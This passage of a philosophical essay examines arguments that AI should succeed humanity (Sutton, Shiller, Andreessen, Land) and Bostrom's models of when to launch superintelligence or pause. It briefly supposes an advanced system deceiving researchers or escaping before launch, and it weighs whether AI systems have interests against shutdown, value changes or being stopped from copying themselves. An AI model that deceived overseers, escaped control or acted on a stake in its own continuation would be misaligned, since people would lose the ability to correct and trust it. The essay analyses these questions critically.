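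This is convincing as an interpretation, at least of Land's main writings. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration* gives it some support, since it also reads Land as opposing any human-centred philosophy and as treating capital as an artificial intelligence alien to humanity. But even if Andreessen misreads Land, his own idea could still be good. He might accept Land's account of how technology and markets drive each other but disagree about where they lead. Markets have so far made most people richer, which Land's theory doesn't explain very well.

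Andreessen needs a reason to expect this to continue. Until now, companies have needed people as workers and customers, so making money has often meant making something people wanted and paying them enough to buy it. If AI systems did nearly all the work, and companies traded mainly with other automated companies, that connection could weaken. People might still do well if they owned the machines, taxed them or had built them to care about humans. But each of these would tie the growth of intelligence to human purposes, and Land would recognize all three as parts of the Human Security System. Effective accelerationists therefore can't safely promise that the process will benefit people while also asking for it to be free of anything that makes it do so.

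Land never made that promise, so his problem is different. In a passage from the end of the essay, quoted in Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026), Lê writes that Land is committed to an absolute, if inhuman, "knowing of the real", and that people can contribute to it only by getting out of the way. Wanting to know what reality is like, even when the answer is humiliating, is an old and admirable human purpose. Land puts it above friendship, pleasure and survival, as some scientists and saints have come close to doing in their own lives. He is free to value knowledge that much, but he hasn't shown that his preference is built into the universe, or given people who also love other things a reason to step aside.

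## Is it a prejudice to want humans to continue?

Land gives people no reason to step aside for machines, but other writers offer a moral one. They think AI systems could one day live better lives than we do, and that anyone who would still prefer a human future is guilty of something like racism. Vox calls people with such views "AI successionists". *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes Vox's definition, which says that successionists regard AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand the world over to it even if humans went extinct.

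The accusation of prejudice deserves an answer because most people accept its premise that nobody's suffering matters less because of the group they belong to.

### The charge of speciesism

The word "speciesism" comes from arguments about animals. According to *Science and Speciesism*, the philosopher Peter Singer used it in *Animal Liberation* (1975) and credited it to Richard Ryder. Singer defined it as a prejudice that puts the interests of our own species ahead of those of every other. He drew on the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is no more important than another's. Applied to machines, the argument runs like this:

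1. It is wrong to give someone's interests less weight because of their race or sex, since neither affects how much those interests matter.
2. A being's species, or the material its mind runs on, doesn't affect this either.
3. Some future AI systems will have interests.
4. So it is wrong to give their interests less weight because they aren't human.

Giving equal weight to the interests of AI systems does not imply that they should replace humans. Singer wanted people to stop mistreating pigs, and a farmer could agree with him without concluding that pigs should replace people. An argument for a world without people must also claim that AI systems would have better lives than ours, or that there would be many more of them, and that this justifies replacing us.

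In the AI industry's best-known accusation of speciesism, Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for worrying about AI. Musk testified to this in court and said that OpenAI exists because of the remark (Fortune, 2026). Accounts differ on when it happened. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* follows Walter Isaacson's biography and places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist' Who Prefers Humans* follows The New York Times and places it at his party in 2015, in front of other guests. Musk is the main source for the story, and he was suing OpenAI when he told it in court. In an earlier interview, he said it was at least "my perception" that Page didn't take AI safety seriously enough (Fortune, 2023). The story is therefore weak evidence of what Page believes.

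### Moravec and Sutton on succession

The most familiar image of AI successors comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book *Mind Children* (1988) described intelligent robots as children who would inherit human culture instead of human genes. People would benefit from the robots' work for a while and then fade away, like elderly parents whose children have left to seek their fortunes.

When elderly parents die, other people's children and grandchildren carry on, which is part of what makes those deaths bearable. Comparing the end of humanity to ordinary family life leaves this out. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that artificial offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. That is a reason to create them, and people could do so while still having human children.

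Richard Sutton has done more than anyone of his scientific standing to defend succession in recent years. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program finds out by trial and error which actions bring rewards, and he won the 2024 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gives four reasons for thinking that succession is inevitable:

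1. No government or organization speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepts all four of Sutton's premises. The last is doubtful within our species, since the cleverest people rarely govern, but it is more plausible between species. Sutton's conclusion is still weaker than it sounds, because he predicts succession to AI or to "augmented humans", so a world run by people with improved brains would fit. Torres complains that the word "successionism" hides this second possibility. In Torres's view, many technologists who reject successionism still want posthumans to take over from our species, as long as they are transformed versions of people.

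In *The future of AI*, a talk of 10 February 2026, Sutton (2026) also called AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and urged people to embrace it with courage and pride. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports an earlier lecture in which he expected an "unalloyed good" and said that many calls for safety are really calls for centralized control. He is trying to advance AI himself, and in July he left the company Keen to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to Constantin (2026) in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*.

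Sutton's reason for pride in designed minds is that, from "the point of view of the universe", their arrival is a great transition, comparable to the appearance of stars and of life. Inevitability alone would not be a reason for pride, since an earthquake may be inevitable too. Sutton adds that we can choose whether to see these minds as our offspring and celebrate them, or as strangers and be horrified.

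Patel replies that kinship wouldn't settle much, because the Nazis were human too, and we would still be alarmed about handing power to the next generation if we learned that they would be Nazis. Sutton answers that most people have never had much say over who runs countries or controls atom bombs, and that humanity's record is poor enough to make him open to change. But Patel points out that even a Russian who was tired of the tsar in the 1900s had good reason to ask what kind of change was on offer.

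Sutton warns against "entitlement", the feeling that because we were here first, things should always go well for us. He also says that any change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If no organization speaks for humanity, none can agree to succession on its behalf, and people can't refuse a change that will happen regardless of what they want. If Sutton takes consent seriously, he has reason to want an institution through which people could say no, and that institution would resemble the control he distrusts.

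### Shiller's argument

Derek Shiller offers an argument that doesn't depend on inevitability. Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that have everything morally important about ours, including consciousness and love, without our vices and illnesses.
2. The land, energy and materials that keep humans alive would support better lives if we used them for such minds.
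3. If we can make future generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we should, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. So once we can do this, we should let the human race end and devote its resources to artificial minds.

The third step concerns choices that affect who will exist. Suppose we burn coal for another fifty years. That would change who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer from a hotter climate in 2200 would never have existed if we had stopped. If their lives are still worth living, we haven't made any of them worse off, yet most people think we would have done wrong. Shiller concludes that we should care how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. And if we shouldn't choose a worse-off population for a small benefit to ourselves, he sees no good reason to deny that we should make a small sacrifice for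 a better-off one.

Under Shiller's proposal for replacing humanity, nobody would die early or lose the right to have children. Each generation would be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have artificial minds for company. Shiller calls replacing ourselves "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but he doesn't claim that refusing would be wrong. He accepts that readers may find the conclusion so unbelievable that it counts against his assumptions.

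Shiller deals quickly with the idea that human imperfections make life richer. Like Bostrom and Ord, he doubts that we happen to have just the right amount of misery, and he adds that designers could give artificial minds whatever limits would be good for them. He also disagrees with those who would rather improve humans, arguing that building a good design from scratch is easier than repairing ours. He is less comfortable with the objection that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial minds could be more varied than people, and that we could still keep "a token number" of humans in small communities. This is a large concession, because it suggests that he objects less to humans existing than to how much land and energy they use.

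Shiller's argument is also weaker than he suggests because he measures what we would lose mainly by how comfortable the last people would be. A woman who coaches a girls' football team or plants oak trees is partly working for people who will come after her, and she would lose something if none did. She might be glad for artificial minds to enjoy the trees, but the football team would be harder to pass on to them.

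Shiller's respect for choice also makes extinction unlikely. If 99 per cent of people had no children, and the remaining 80 million formed couples who each raised four, their numbers would double every generation and pass ten billion after seven. Extinction would require someone to stop them from having children, which Shiller rules out.

### What replacement takes for granted

Shiller assumes that machines can be conscious and doesn't try to prove it, though he offers a short argument in a footnote. If neurons produce our behaviour by performing certain functions, and engineers can copy those functions, then they can build something that acts as we do, and we would be under considerable pressure to think it feels as we do. The argument is reasonable up to a point, but a system trained on human writing might talk about joy only because people do. If we are wrong about machine consciousness,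 a planet of machines that seem happy would contain no happiness. Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to doubt whether we could ever know if machines are conscious.

Ignoring real feelings in AI systems would also be a terrible mistake, so uncertainty about whether they feel anything doesn't justify treating them cruelly. But people can correct that mistake once they discover it, while nobody could bring humanity back after learning that its successors felt nothing. That is a strong reason to wait, even for someone who finds Shiller persuasive.

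The argument also requires a common scale for very different lives. An engineer could build a mind that wanted only to count grains of sand and was ecstatic whenever it did. If pleasure or satisfied desire is all that makes a life go well, this mind lives better than almost any human. This example probably wouldn't trouble Shiller, since the artificial minds he describes fall in love and write novels. But then he is judging them by goods that humans value, and it is less clear why an unprejudiced judge would choose those.

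Even counting the lives is difficult. Sutton wonders whether an AI might send copies of itself to study different subjects and then absorb what they learned, if it could do so without damaging its own mind. If a thousand copies merge every evening, it isn't obvious whether a good day for them counts as a good day for a thousand minds or for one. The answer could change any total based on the number of minds by a factor of a thousand.

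Finally, someone who favours replacement must believe that more value elsewhere can justify ending what already exists. In Shiller's version, replacement harms no identifiable person, so an opponent can't object just by pointing to victims. Williams and Cohen each explain what else could be wrong with it.

### Williams on the human point of view

In *The Human Prejudice*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams argues that people need no outside justification for favouring human beings. He thinks critics of speciesism take this preference as a claim that humans are more important absolutely. The universe has no point of view from which to rank humans first, but people can still say that humans are more important to *us*, which is unsurprising.

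If the universe has no point of view, then Sutton's admiration for the age of design is that of one human being, and other humans are free not to share it.

Williams also rejects the comparison with racism. Few racists, he argues, have thought that "he's black" was a reason in itself. When they had to justify themselves, they invented further reasons, such as claims about intelligence, and those were false. People who favour humans don't usually give further reasons. Firefighters go into a burning building because there are human beings inside, without first checking whether they are rational.

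A critic might say that a prejudice is no better when people don't make excuses for it. Grau, in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams but lists several such complaints from the philosopher Julian Savulescu, including that Williams underestimates how similar speciesism is to racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. The objection has some force, since a racist could also stop giving reasons and just say "he's one of us".

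Williams's comparison also depends on animals being unable to speak for themselves, which may not be true of AI. Racists had to produce reasons partly because their victims could speak and demand them. Animals can't, so Williams says the only question about them is how we should treat them. He recognizes that this would change if intelligent aliens arrived, and that a person who still saw only that question would have "seriously underestimated the problem". An AI system that had interests and could argue for them would be in the aliens' position, so people would owe it an explanation.

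Williams then imagines aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. After studying our history, they conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Someone who wanted to judge humanity only by principles that any rational being could share might have to agree with them. Williams thinks the attempt to rise above the human point of view could end there, and the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

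Shiller's paper comes close to the position Williams imagined, apart from the use of force. Asking whose side someone is on doesn't refute it, because they could answer that they are on the side of whoever would live best. Williams can reply only that they have given up a loyalty most people feel, and he admits that group loyalty often comes with lies and violence. He is more convincing if we separate continuing to exist from ruling over others. A small nation can refuse to disappear without proving that it is better than its neighbours, but it does need a justification for enslaving them.

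### Cohen on keeping what we have

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a kind of conservatism that has little to do with conservative parties. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) describes a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. Suppose a museum could melt down a good bronze statue and use the metal to cast a slightly more beautiful one. Many people would still keep the old statue.

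Cohen thinks people value things in two ways that such a comparison misses. They may value a statue as that particular statue, not only for its beauty. Or they may value something because of its relation to them, as parents love their own child without believing she is the best child. He adds more briefly that people must accept some things as given instead of shaping everything to suit themselves.

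All this applies to humanity. Someone can love the human species, with its songs and jokes, and see its end as a loss even if every individual human died peacefully of old age. Similarly, when a language dies out because parents teach their children a more useful one, something valuable is lost, even if nobody was wronged and the new language is better in every respect.

Cohen doesn't say how much this loss matters. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007) quotes an earlier draft in which Cohen tells readers not to expect him to weigh his conservative truth against others. A review of his collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* also describes the bias as not absolute. So Cohen gives a reason to refuse a slightly better replacement for humanity, but we can't tell what he should say about a vastly better one.

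Attempts to explain the bias tend to weaken it. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases it on people's attachment to valuable things in their lives and the pain of losing them. He defends it only when the replacement would be "somewhat" more valuable. On this account, the reason to keep humanity would fade if people gradually stopped caring whether it continued. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that someone who judges acts by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as valuable in itself. But then humanity's long history only adds to its value, and enough happy machines could still be worth more.

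In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) ask whether Cohen's bias also counts against enhancing people. It may, but less strongly, since an enhanced woman still exists afterwards, with her memories and friends.

The bias isn't specific to humans. Once AI systems with valuable lives exist, Cohen's reasoning also counts against scrapping them for a better model.

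### Carlsmith on replacement and control

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds something alarming in both the wish to replace humanity and the wish to keep the future under human control. In a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, he summarized his essay series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He starts with the paperclipper, an imaginary AI that turns all available matter into paperclips. People usually find it frightening because paperclips are worthless. He points out that it also kills, steals and overthrows governments, which would be wrong whatever it built afterwards.

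A total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being in the world as possible, has a goal with the same structure as the paperclipper's. The atoms in existing people are almost certainly not in the arrangement that produces the most happiness. Carlsmith contrasts this with how decent people treat a neighbour who spends his weekends on a pointless hobby. Someone could make better use of his garden, but it's his, and they leave him alone as long as he isn't torturing anyone in it.

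This is a good objection to anyone who would impose replacement, but it has less force against Shiller, who wouldn't impose it either. Humans currently claim the whole Earth, and a norm of respecting boundaries also can't by itself determine how much of it, or of space, they should keep if other minds come to need room.

Carlsmith next considers people who want to make sure the future follows their values. Many who worry about AI hope to give it human values so that later generations, human or artificial, will want what we want. He thinks this can look like tyranny over people who can't answer back if no values have special authority. He also worries about the methods. We think it acceptable to change someone's mind by argument but not by brainwashing, and he thinks developers already treat AI systems in ways that would be intolerable if done to humans.

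He still thinks some influence on future values is acceptable, and he doesn't want to trust AI blindly. His series begins with Timothy Treadwell, an activist who tried to live gently among grizzly bears and was eventually killed and eaten by one. Patel suggests a similar balance when he tells Sutton that parents shouldn't plan for a son to become president but can reasonably teach him to be honest. An AI developer who followed this example would try to build systems that refuse to do serious harm, without deciding what the world should look like in a thousand years.

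### A painless end

Suppose everyone on Earth dies in their sleep one night, without warning, pain or fear. Machines then run a population of conscious AI systems that are happier than people ever were. Say there would have been 10 billion humans with a well-being of 50 each, and there are now 100 billion AI systems with a well-being of 80 each.

A total utilitarian adds up everyone's well-being:

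*V* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ,

where *w*₁ is the well-being of the first individual, and so on for all *n* of them. This gives 500 billion for the human world and 8,000 billion for the AI world. So the change was for the better, and if nothing else would have produced as much, whoever brought it about did the right thing. In practice most utilitarians would never trust anyone who claimed to know all this, and would support a firm rule against mass killing. But their theory gives them no objection to the case as described.

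The theory's greatest weakness is how easily it justifies replacing people. If the machines could later design AI systems with a well-being of 81, the same calculation would favour ending the first 100 billion too, and so on without limit. The theory also deals badly with doubt about consciousness. A utilitarian who maximizes expected value would make the exchange whenever the probability that the AI systems feel anything is above 500/8,000, or about 6 per cent. That could mean killing everyone for beings who probably have no experiences, although the option of waiting for better evidence should make even this utilitarian hesitate.

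Williams would side with the people asleep in their beds. He would say that there is no cosmic point of view from which 8,000 outweighs 500. This is the right reaction to a massacre, but it is weakest if the AI systems already exist and can be loyal to their own kind. If there is only enough power for one population, each can ask its members which side they are on, but neither can work out from loyalty what would be fair.

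Cohen would say that something irreplaceable has been lost and that no number of happy machines could make up for it. He could also accept that the new world contains more value. His position is weakest if the gain is enormous, because he never says when a gain would be large enough to justify the loss.

The case is a limited test of whether we value humanity itself, however, because it involves killing eight billion people. Anyone who believes in a right to life would condemn that, even if they didn't care whether the species survived, and would equally condemn killing eight billion AI systems that had the same right. Shiller's version is a better test, because people freely have fewer children until no humans are left. The utilitarian's verdict hardly changes, and Cohen would still see a loss. Williams has less to say, because there is no enemy to resist. Many people would find such an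 ending very sad, but it is hard to identify anyone it would wrong.

People who wanted to prevent such an ending could try to persuade others to have children, but its sadness alone would not justify forcing anyone to.

### Replacement and moral consideration

People can forbid AI systems to replace humanity and still give them moral consideration. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's view that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves. If those systems have interests, he is right. But a family can owe a lodger decent treatment without owing him the house, and it likewise doesn't follow from AI systems' interests that they should succeed us.

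Williams gives no support to people who would deny AI systems any consideration. He says that concern for other creatures is part of a humane outlook, and objects only to the idea that it must come from a standpoint outside human life. Carlsmith thinks AI systems may well become moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake, and wants developers to face that possibility now.

The two commitments can still conflict. If AI systems have interests, then switching them off, altering their values or preventing them from copying themselves may harm them, and people would need a more serious reason than convenience, such as protecting human survival. The conflict would be much harder to manage with 100 billion such systems than with a few thousand, whatever their legal status. Nobody wrongs a mind by not creating it, so people who want humanity to continue can avoid much of the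 problem by being slow to create minds whose claims they would later have to refuse.

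## Does slowing AI to protect people cost more than it saves?

If advanced AI could cure diseases and lengthen lives, then building it slowly means that some people will die whom it could have saved. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Some defenders of the Overcoming view conclude that rules meant to protect people from AI will lead to more deaths than they prevent. Unlike the argument from thermodynamics, this one is based on a concern for human life that people on both sides share.

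### Andreessen on preventable deaths

The popular version of this argument comes from Andreessen's October 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". It claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that an AI could have prevented, had it existed, "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* also quotes him calling AI "our Philosopher's Stone", after the substance that alchemists hoped would make gold and prolong life.

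Slowing AI to protect people isn't murder, even if some people die whom faster development would have saved. A regulator who asks for another year of trials on a heart drug may know that some patients will die waiting for it. She hasn't murdered them, because she doesn't intend their deaths and is trying to protect other patients from a drug that might be harmful. If failing to prevent a preventable death were murder, an investor who funded a photo-sharing app instead of malaria nets would be guilty too.

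Apart from the accusation, Andreessen's point is that delaying AI means losing lives it would have saved, which is true of anything that saves lives. But he leaves out the lives AI could end, which another Fortune article (2023) raised. That article also questioned whether anyone really wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. Some people do now want to halt all advanced AI, which would also hold back medicine. A narrower rule could restrict the most general systems but still allow programs that only design drugs.

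### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the argument much more carefully. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds. In response to the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for heart disease, which may kill the patient but is her only chance of a long life.

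His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years, because people live to about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that if the launch goes well, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. On these figures, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent.

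The exact number of centuries hardly matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people would live for another 1,000 years. If *x* is the chance of catastrophe, launching gives an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,000 years and never launching gives 40. So launching is better whenever

*x* < 1 − 40/1,000 = 96 per cent.

If ageing proves hard to cure and people gain only 20 years, Bostrom calculates that the threshold falls much further, to 33 per cent.

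A threshold of 96 per cent should make us suspicious. If an alchemist in 1400 had an elixir with a 5 per cent chance of giving everyone alive another thousand years and a 95 per cent chance of killing them all, by this reasoning he should have released it, since 5 per cent of 1,000 years is 50 years. Had he done so, probably nobody alive today would have been born. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly objects that the reasoning would have justified every earlier generation in gambling everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view.

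### Waiting a year

Developers don't have to choose between launching today and never launching. Suppose a company has a finished system and could spend another year making it safer. As another illustrative figure, suppose that 0.7 per cent of people die in that year. Let *r*₀ be the risk of catastrophe if the company launches now and *r*₁ the risk if it launches a year later. Launching now can be expected to save a share 1 − *r*₀ of the people alive today, while waiting saves (1 − 0.007) × (1 − *r*₁). So waiting saves more of them when

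*r*₀ − *r*₁ > 0.007 × (1 − *r*₁).

A delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of an unsafe launch by more than the share of people who die during the wait, multiplied by the chance that the later launch is safe. That chance matters because the people who die waiting would have gained from superintelligence only if it had gone well. If 0.7 per cent of people die during the wait and the risk is near 20 per cent, the risk must fall by more than about 0.007 × 0.8, or 0.56 percentage points.

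| Risk of launching now | Fall in risk that justifies a year's wait | Share of the danger the year must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 points | 70% |
| 5% | 0.67 points | 13% |
| 20% | 0.56 points | 2.8% |
| 50% | 0.35 points | 0.7% |
| 80% | 0.14 points | 0.2% |

The premises that rule out a permanent ban can therefore support a pause. If the risk is 20 per cent, a year of safety work is worth the present lives lost during the delay even if it removes only 3 per cent of the risk, or 0.6 percentage points. If the risk is 1 per cent, the year would have to remove most of it, and the company should probably launch. Counting years of life instead of lives makes waiting a little more attractive, because most people also live through the extra year. At 20 per cent, the required reduction falls to about 0.46 percentage points.

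Nobody can measure such a risk to within half a percentage point. Bostrom assumes that safety tests would usually fail to distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk. The company would have to judge whether another year's work was likely to help, and it could not confirm afterwards how much the work had helped. People who disagree about a pause may therefore accept the same arithmetic and differ only about how dangerous the system is.

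### How long should a pause last?

In a fuller model, Bostrom lets safety work reduce the risk steadily and finds the launch date that gives people alive today the most expected years:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ].

Here *t* is the best waiting time, in years, *p*₀ is the risk today, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The annual death rate is *m*₀ before a successful launch and *m*₁ after it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best.

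If launching now carries a 20 per cent risk and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best wait is more than nine years. If safety work achieves nothing, waiting only lets more people die, and launching immediately is best by this calculation even at a risk of 95 per cent. The best wait is also short if safety work progresses very fast, because the work is soon done.

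One of Bostrom's inputs overstates how many people would die during a short delay. He turns a remaining life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76 per cent a year in a population of 8.2 billion. Both figures can be right, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. The lower figure is more relevant to a decision about the next few years, and using it in the formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years. That is probably a little too long, since the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages, but the best wait is still years rather than months. So even someone who cares only about people alive today, and accepts Bostrom's other assumptions, has reason to support a much longer pause than he suggests.

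Bostrom also argues that a pause is most useful just before deployment, because researchers can then test the AGI itself, rather than only weaker systems, and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then at 25 per cent a year for another year, and then slows down. A risk of 20 per cent would fall to about 10 per cent before the slowdown, when it would be best to launch. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and be ready to pause before they release it widely.

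Readers may remember only the first half. In his newsletter *Import AI 445*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) introduces the paper with the words "so we should go for it", though he adds that a pause might make sense at the very end.

The rates of progress in this scenario are guesses. The plan also assumes that a finished system does no harm while it waits in the laboratory. A system powerful enough to be worth studying might deceive the researchers or escape from them before launch. Anyone who expects this has a reason to slow down before the system is finished. The plan also requires companies that have raced for years to stop just when they could earn the most by continuing.

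### What the averages leave out

The results depend a good deal on how much people value distant years. If each future year counts 3 per cent less than the one before, the threshold in the 1,000-year example falls from 96 per cent to about 44 per cent. Bostrom also points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. When he allows for a mild version of this caution, most of the waits get longer.

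An average doesn't show who gets the extra years either. If superintelligence goes well but only one survivor in ten gets the treatment, and the rest still have 40 years left, the average is 136 years and the threshold falls to 71 per cent. If only one in a hundred gets it, the threshold is 19 per cent. The simple model also treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as a plan that would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says, surely rightly, that most people would find such a plan morally reprehensible.

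Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on a person's age. If the risk from AI is near 20 per cent, an 85-year-old man with a one in ten chance of dying this year should agree to wait a year only if doing so cuts that risk by at least 8 percentage points, while a healthy 20-year-old needs a cut of only about 0.06 points. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people have the least to lose and the most to gain, so a society that gives priority to the worst off should launch earlier. This is a serious argument against treating delay as the compassionate choice, but it holds only if the treatments reach those people.

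Some people may not want a much longer life. Bostrom considers the view that about seventy years is enough for a full life. If so, old people have little to gain from superintelligence and young people have a lot to lose, so the best launch date is much later. He replies that extra years in old age now seem unappealing largely because of illness, loneliness and pain, which a successful launch could remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. These patients clearly valued being alive, but their answers are little evidence about the value of a ninth century of life. For someone who wanted 100 more healthy years and saw no value in the next 900, the threshold would be 60 per cent.

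The model also leaves out fates worse than death. For example, whoever controls the AI could keep everyone else in servitude for centuries, and longer lives would make that worse.

Perhaps the most important thing Bostrom leaves out is an estimate of how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. He says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. A government could try to make such medicine likelier by funding research on ageing and AI tools for biology, while restricting the most general AI systems. This would reduce both the danger from AI and the number of people who die during the wait.

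### Who may take the risk?

People could not opt out of a launch of superintelligence the way a patient with heart disease can refuse surgery. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom complains that Bostrom says "not a word about consent". He would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree, since requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban. He also suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000, though he cites no survey.

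In the forum discussion, Bostrom answers a similar objection by saying that one can analyse what is good for a patient without settling who should decide. That defends the analysis, but consent still affects what anyone may do with the result. For example, a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs her even if the operation succeeds.

Delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it. A woman dying of cancer might accept a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe for the chance that superintelligence would cure her, and a pause takes that chance away. She has a strong claim to try an experimental drug that endangers only herself but a much weaker claim to one that might start a deadly epidemic, and superintelligence is more like the second drug.

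### Counting people who don't exist yet

Future generations can't consent, but many people think their lives matter too. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that if each of the 10 trillion stars in our local supercluster of galaxies could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling space would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives.

He concludes that we should not hurry, even though this looks like an overwhelming argument for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculates that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If the future could last a billion years, for example, a year's pause loses about a billionth of it, so the pause is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than one in a billion. When we counted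 only people alive today, at a risk near 20 per cent, the reduction had to be more than five million times as large.

The 2026 paper doesn't contradict this, because Bostrom had already written in 2003 that someone who cared only about existing people would have to balance the danger of extinction against the danger that those people would die of old age first. Neither paper supports a permanent ban, since humanity might need advanced AI to settle space. The 2003 argument also gives limited support to people who want humans to continue, because Bostrom's larger estimates include simulated minds, so the total could be just as high if machines replaced us.

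*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* says the belief that AI needs a different framework from housing policy, medicine or even war comes from *Astronomical Waste*. Someone who doubts that paper's enormous numbers, as the essay does, can still care a little about future people. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumed that people would give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, this lengthens the wait before launch from eight months to eleven years. People alive today could still expect about 1,008 more years instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 per cent to 6.

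It is less clear how much people do care. Another commenter points to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. A third replies that governments plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone lived happily until death. Giving up a tenth of a very long life seems modest compared with what many parents already sacrifice for their children.

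### Would rivals make a pause pointless?

Many opponents of a pause say that it is futile because rivals won't stop, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that pausing kills people. If rivals would build the same systems at the same time anyway, the cures would also arrive at the same time, and one company's pause would not cause any deaths. A pause can cause many deaths only if it delays AI, and that delay can also give safety researchers more time.

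Bostrom warns that a pause might still do harm by shifting work on the most powerful systems to less scrupulous developers, less cooperative states or secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once the pause ended. Enforcing a pause could also require enough surveillance and control to push the world towards totalitarianism.

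The effect of a rival on how long a company can usefully delay depends on how far behind the rival is. Suppose a company is six months ahead of a more careless rival, and its own launch would carry a 20 per cent risk compared with 30 per cent for the rival's. The company can spend almost six months on safety and still launch first, and this pause is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by at least about 0.28 percentage points. If the company waits much longer, the rival launches instead and the world faces the 30 per cent risk. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He adds that any lead at present is only a few months.

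A longer pause requires an agreement. Rivals would die in a catastrophe too, so they might not carry on regardless of what others did, as the objection assumes they would. If two leading developers both believed that pausing together for a year would halve a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, both would have a reason to want the pause. Each might still cheat if it feared that the other would, or if it cared more about winning than about a danger it thought small.

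Developers may also accept more risk than humanity should. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles. Better safety techniques might therefore encourage such actors to launch AGI sooner, so sharing them would not always make the world safer.

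An agreement to slow AI could be temporary and cover only some uses. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. It is uncertain whether they would agree, but a company that says it can't stop because of its rivals could at least say on what terms it would stop.

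## What rules follow if human limits are to be preserved?

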